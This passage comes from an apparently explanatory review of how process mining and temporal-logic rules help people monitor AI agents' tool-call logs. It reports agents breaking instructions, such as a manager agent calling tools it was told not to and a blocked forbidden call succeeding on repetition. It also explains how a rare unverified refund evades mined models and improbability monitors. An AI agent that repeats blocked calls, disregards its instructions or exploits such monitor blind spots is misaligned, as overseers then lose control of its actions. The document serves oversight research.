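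Cho and colleagues tested how early failure can be predicted by using only the first part of each run. On SWE-agent, the AUROC was 0.66 with the first quarter of the run, 0.73 with the first half and 0.77 with the whole run. But an overseer cannot tell when a run in progress is half over. The cuts may also leak information about the outcome, since failed SWE-agent runs are longer on average, and so are their first halves.

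The researchers then simulated a monitor that uses fixed rules to raise an alarm. The rules combine a threshold on the number of different states visited with a threshold on the run's cycle rate, which appears to be the share of steps that return to an activity already used. The researchers report the monitor's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here has its usual meaning, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failed runs that set off an alarm. The last column gives the F1 score of an alarm that goes off on every run. Cho and colleagues report this score for SWE-agent, and for the other datasets it follows from their figures.

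| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 of the monitor | F1 of flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 85.9% | 95.5% | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| τ²-bench airline | 76.0% | 79.2% | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| τ²-bench retail | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.409 | 0.49 |
| SWE-smith | 16.0% | 100.0% | 0.276 | 0.28 |

Only the airline monitor does better than flagging every run. On SWE-agent, 84.3% of the test runs failed, so even an alarm raised at random would usually be right. The test set has about 400 runs, of which about 63 succeeded. The published precision and recall imply that the monitor flags about 375 runs, including 53 of the successful ones. The researchers calculate that stopping runs at the alarm would save 68% of the computation. It would also stop most of the runs that would have succeeded.

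The alarm may do little more than track how many steps a run has taken. Cho and colleagues found two groups of failed SWE-agent runs, averaging 99 and 29 steps, with cycle rates of 0.924 and 0.755. Both rates imply roughly seven different activities per run. If a run keeps using the same seven activities, its cycle rate rises with every step and passes the monitor's threshold of 0.778 after about 32 steps. On average, the monitor went off 32% of the way through a run, or about 28 steps into a run of average length. Comparing the monitor with an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps would show whether the automaton adds anything.

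A stricter cycle-rate threshold is more promising. At 0.957, every alarm on SWE-agent was correct, although the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failures and went off, on average, 59% of the way through a run. An operator could let these alarms stop runs automatically, since they would seldom stop one that would have succeeded.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues got better results with states designed for the specific danger. They tested ProbGuard on seven simulated driving scenarios, and it warned of every violation in advance. At a setting that caused no false alarms, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. A driver couldn't react in a hundredth of a second, but stricter settings gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning.

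ProbGuard adds its warnings to the prompt of a household agent's language model. This cut unsafe behavior by 65%, while the agents completed 80% as many tasks as before. A version that stopped the agent instead cut unsafe behavior by 94%, but the agents completed even fewer tasks. These reductions depend on someone having first written down what counts as unsafe.

### Looking for a cause

Per-state figures can show where failed runs differ from successful ones. In failed SWE-smith runs, 31% of visits to the file editor involved an error, compared with 12% in successful runs. Failed runs also repeated the loop of editing and reading the result more often, 8.4 times compared with 5.1. An engineer could start by looking at the editor, but the figures don't show that it caused the failures. Harder bugs would lead to more edits, errors and failures even with a perfect editor.

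Sorting the failures is useful too. Of the failed SWE-agent runs, 44% were long, and many of these got stuck in repeated edits. The other 56% were short, and nearly all of them submitted a patch in the normal way. A limit on repeated edits might help with the long runs, but it would not help with the short ones, where the agent gave a wrong answer without getting stuck.

Fournier and colleagues looked for causes in the agent's instructions. In their toy calculator, 290 runs on the same formula took different paths. They call a split a decision point if the developer intended it and a variation point if it arose by accident. To tell the two apart, they extracted a model of how the tool calls depend on each other and turned one of its splits into a rule in plain English. They then had a language model search the agents' prompts for a matching instruction.

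The split that Fournier and colleagues chose came after a division. Sometimes the calculator agent did the addition that followed, and sometimes the manager agent did, although its prompt told it to delegate. The language model cited an instruction to do multiplication first, then division, then addition, as implying the rule. But as Fournier and colleagues noticed, that instruction covers only the order of the operations, not which agent performs them. A developer who accepted the language model's answer would have mistaken a breach of the instructions for an intended choice.

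The mined views helped here by showing a split that deserved attention. A person who knew what the agents were supposed to do still had to decide whether the split was intended. The evidence comes from one application and one formula, and nobody compared the method with having a developer read a sample of the logs.

### Checking a rule

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, needs no extracted model. An expert writes rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, and software checks each run against them. One rule might be that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. For the refund agent, it could be that every r has a v somewhere before it. A run's compliance score is

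1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

The software can also check rules while the agent is working. Before each tool call, it adds the proposed call to the steps so far and blocks the call if the resulting sequence breaks a rule. This works for a rule against refunds before verification, because the proposed refund itself breaks the rule. It doesn't work for a rule that every refund must be followed by a reply, because the reply could still come at any point before the run ends.

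Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on twelve kinds of artificial task with arithmetic tools, using rules generated from correct runs. Right answers often came from runs that broke the rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly, but its runs passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 on compliance but answered only 43% of the tasks correctly. An overseer who judges runs by their outcome would miss the rule violations in runs that reached the right answer.

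Blocking a forbidden call and warning the agent raised average compliance for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered it for the other two. However, a blocked call goes through in this setting if the agent repeats it with the same arguments, so the refund agent's second attempt at an unverified refund would succeed. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations, which left the agent no chance to recover. Three of the seven models had lower compliance in this setting than in any other, including the one without blocking. A shop would probably want to block unverified refunds every time but let the conversation continue.

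Like average fitness, the compliance score can hide a rare danger. If the verification rule is one of 20 rules with equal weight, a run that issues an unverified refund but follows the other 19 rules still scores 0.95. The list of broken rules is more useful to overseers than the score because it shows that the verification was missed.

Rules also take effort. Elkoussy and Perez point out that experts have to write them in real deployments, and that a wrong rule gives wrong scores. Their rules do not cover timing, privacy or coordination between agents. A rule can only use what the log records, so a refund after a failed verification passes the check if v does not include the result.

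### Changing the agent

In *COMPASS* (2025), Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth use mined models to improve an agent's prompt. Their agent answers questions about the semiconductor industry by writing database queries. Its search tool finds the name of an entry, its describe tool lists the facts about that entry, and its query tool runs the finished query. For each version of the prompt, the researchers had the agent answer 69 questions ten times each, for a total of 690 runs.

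The researchers split the first 690 runs by the agent's own assessment of success and mined a model from each group. In the unsuccessful runs, the agent more often went straight from a search to a query without looking at the facts in between (14% compared with 9%). It then tended to guess, fail and try again. The researchers also noticed that the software stopped the agent after ten cycles, a limit the prompt did not mention. They added it to the prompt, along with a description of which actions are allowed when.

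With the new prompt, premature queries fell from 10% to 5%. The researchers also hoped for more consistent answers, but the evidence that they got them is weak. The standard deviation between runs fell only from 3.3% to 3.0%, and it fell for just 24 of the 69 questions. The share of runs that the agent considered successful dropped from 69% to 65%.

In a second round, they found that runs alternating between exploring the database and querying it did better, and they wrote a prompt that recommended this. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the answers matched the correct ones. A question with more hops requires the agent to follow more links in the database.

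| Prompt | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| With allowed actions and the cycle limit | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| With alternating phases | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With both new prompts, the agent did better on questions with one to three hops and worse on those with four. Dorsch and colleagues suggest that fixed steps make the agent more reliable but also more rigid. They may be right, but the differences are small, and they tested the new prompts on the same questions they had used to find the problems. The first revision also made two changes at once, so telling the agent about the ten-cycle limit could account for the entire gain.

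The study still gives the most direct evidence that a mined model can lead to a useful change. Someone looked at the model, saw a habit, and wrote an instruction against it, and the habit became half as common. However, a table of how often each tool follows another would have shown the same habit. The researchers used the model to view frequencies and didn't report its fitness or precision, so the study can't show whether a model that scores better on these measures leads to better prompts.

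Fournier and colleagues went through a similar cycle with their calculator. They first gave the manager agent an empty list of tools, but it still called tools. They then rewrote the task and the manager's description to forbid tool use more firmly, and in the next model only the calculator agent called tools. Mining the runs again after the first fix was worthwhile, because a developer would reasonably have expected an empty tool list to stop the manager's calls. The clean result after the second fix doesn't rule out rare calls, since even with another 290 runs, the manager could still be calling tools in up to 1% of runs, at 95% confidence.

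Explicit rules can change an agent as well. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small language model with a reward for following the rules and getting the task right. Half of the reward depended on compliance, and the other half on correct answers and closeness to a correct run. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13% to 57% and compliance from 0.56 to 0.78. These gains are much larger than those in *COMPASS*, but the researchers already knew the right procedure for every task.

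### Running the extracted workflow

A still more ambitious use is to run the extracted model in place of the agent. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns repeated runs of the same task into a program that calls the tools in a fixed order and uses a language model only where the runs leave a choice open. Errors in the extracted model then directly affect how the task is carried out, because the program may execute any path the extracted model allows.

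*TraceCompiler* treats a call as dependent on an earlier one only if it uses a value that the earlier call alone could have supplied, such as an access token. The order of the calls is not enough evidence. The researchers tested a simplified version of this rule on 15,775 known dependencies in artificial travel dialogues, and it scored an F1 of 0.94. Assuming that each call depends on the one before it scored 0.71, as did keeping only neighboring pairs that recur often, which some process miners do. The comparison is uneven because the simplified rule used information about which calls shared a value, while the other methods used only the order. But the low scores show that neighboring steps often don't depend on each other.

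The researchers compiled one task, requesting money through the payment app Venmo, into a working program. The three recorded runs of the task took 34 calls in total, about half of them only to look up how the tools work. The program makes the same three requests in 11 calls if it is already logged in.

El Yadouni and Li tested the program on new requests by holding out each of the three runs in turn and letting the program use only the ways of finding the recipient that appeared in the other two. It passed 15 of 21 checks on the final state of the apps. All six failures came from one held-out run, whose recipient appeared only in the phone's contacts, not in the Venmo friend list. The agent had not searched the contacts in either of the other runs, so the program stopped without requesting any money. The test covers a single task, and the researchers wrote by hand the code that interprets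 each request.

For a second task, *TraceCompiler* refused to produce a program because the log did not show whether the recorded runs added songs to a music playlist or removed them. Refusing is sensible when the two possibilities have opposite effects and the program can't undo a mistake.

This approach can miss the refund agent's need to verify before issuing a refund. If verification returns a code that the refund tool requires, a value passes between the two calls, and the program must verify first. If verification is only an instruction in the prompt, no value passes between them, so the rule about values gives no reason to put verification before the refund. *TraceCompiler* might even remove the verification call because nothing uses its result. It has a label for steps that a policy requires, which would protect the call, but it can apply the label only if the policy appears in the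 logs.

El Yadouni and Li take the terms fitness, precision and generalization from process mining, but they do not measure fitness or precision with its methods, and they make no claim about conformance. One of their mistakes shows why it is useful to test a model by running it. They first claimed that the payment program needed both ways of finding a recipient, because the runs had used both. But a log records only the path the agent took, so it could not show whether another path would have worked. When they ran the program with each way alone, searching the phone's contacts was enough for all three requests.

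### When the important step is rare

Process mining often treats rare behavior as noise. In an office log, a step that occurs once in ten thousand cases may be a typing error, and leaving it out makes the diagram easier to read. Cho and colleagues likewise drop most steps seen only once, to remove one-off digressions.

Agent logs contain noise too, such as odd labels from parsing a tool's output. But software records the tool calls themselves, so a refund that appears once in the log almost certainly happened. An overseer may care more about that refund than about all the agent's routine actions.

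Suppose the refund agent's log has 1,000 runs in the usual proportions, except that in one of them the agent pays a refund immediately and then replies (r, e). The step from the start to r occurs only once, so the filter removes it, and an overseer who looks only at the automaton won't learn that it happened. The run is still in the log, but it no longer fits the automaton, so replaying the log would put it at the top of the list of badly fitting runs. The filter does little harm if the analyst also reports the steps the filter removed.

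The unverified refund s, r, e is harder to catch. If it is the one unusual run among the 1,000, the filter removes none of its transitions, because start→s, s→r and r→e each occur hundreds of times. The automaton therefore accepts the run whether the filter is on or off. The run is dangerous because of the combination of its steps, which the directly-follows automaton does not record.

Adding probabilities to the model doesn't help. In the refund chain, the unverified refund, sre, has a surprisal of only 2.7 bits, less than either of the proper runs svre and vse, which together make up half of the log. A monitor that looks for improbable runs would rank the unverified refund as less suspicious than half of the agent's ordinary conversations. The measures of improbability that Cho and colleagues use would have the same problem.

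A classifier trained on outcomes would do no better. A customer who receives an unverified refund is satisfied, so the run may well be labeled a success. Even if the label were correct, one example in 1,000 is too little to learn from. And even if a classifier caught 90% of unverified refunds and wrongly flagged only 5% of other runs, it would raise about 55 false alarms for each unverified refund it caught.

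ProbGuard does the opposite with rare steps. Its smoothing gives a small probability even to steps that have never occurred, unless an expert has ruled them out. This is safer for an alarm, because a short log is weak evidence about rare events. In a diagram for people to read, it would add many steps that the agent may never take.

### Models for overview, rules for known dangers

One can reply that this asks too much of mined models, which are meant to give an overview of what an agent usually does. On this view, overseers should use explicit rules for known dangers. They can find the one bad run in 1,000 by checking, in a single pass through the log, that every r has an earlier v. This check gives no false alarms if the names in the log are right, and it needs no automaton, alignment or threshold.

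People can write rules for known dangers without mining the logs to discover them. ProbGuard, which had the strongest results on preventing harm, used states that experts had designed around safety rules. One of the two surprises in the calculator could also have been found without mining. The prompt already said that the manager agent must not call tools, so a rule based on that sentence would have caught the violations.

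The other surprise was that the calculator agent sometimes evaluated parentheses in a formula that had none. Nobody would have thought to write a rule against that. The researchers also discovered the habit of premature queries in *COMPASS* by looking at the model. Mined models can thus reveal problems that nobody foresaw and that an overseer with only a list of rules would miss.

But these problems were easy to find. The premature queries occurred in about one run in ten, and the call to evaluate parentheses stood out because the tool didn't belong in the run at all. Both methods would miss a rare, unforeseen danger made up of ordinary steps, because nobody has written a rule for it and the model doesn't distinguish it from normal behavior. The run s, r, e would be an example if no one at the shop had thought about verification.

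An overseer can narrow this gap by reading the rare steps as well as the common ones. Reading every rare run of SWE-agent is impractical, because 82% of its runs follow a path that no other run takes. But the automaton built from its failed runs has only 60 steps, and a person can read these and any that the filter removed in a few minutes.

Engineers can also find new rules by testing paths that the automaton allows but the logs don't contain. If an engineer tries the path s, r, e on the refund tool and it works, the shop can write the verification rule, which then applies to every past and future run.

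Once the rule exists, the analyst can build it into the model by splitting the search state into searches before and after verification. A refund that directly follows a search without verification then becomes a separate step, which occurs once in the log of 1,000 runs. If the filter is on, the automaton drops this step and the run shows up as not fitting the model. Otherwise, the step stays in the diagram, and the overseer has to notice a count of 1 among counts in the hundreds.
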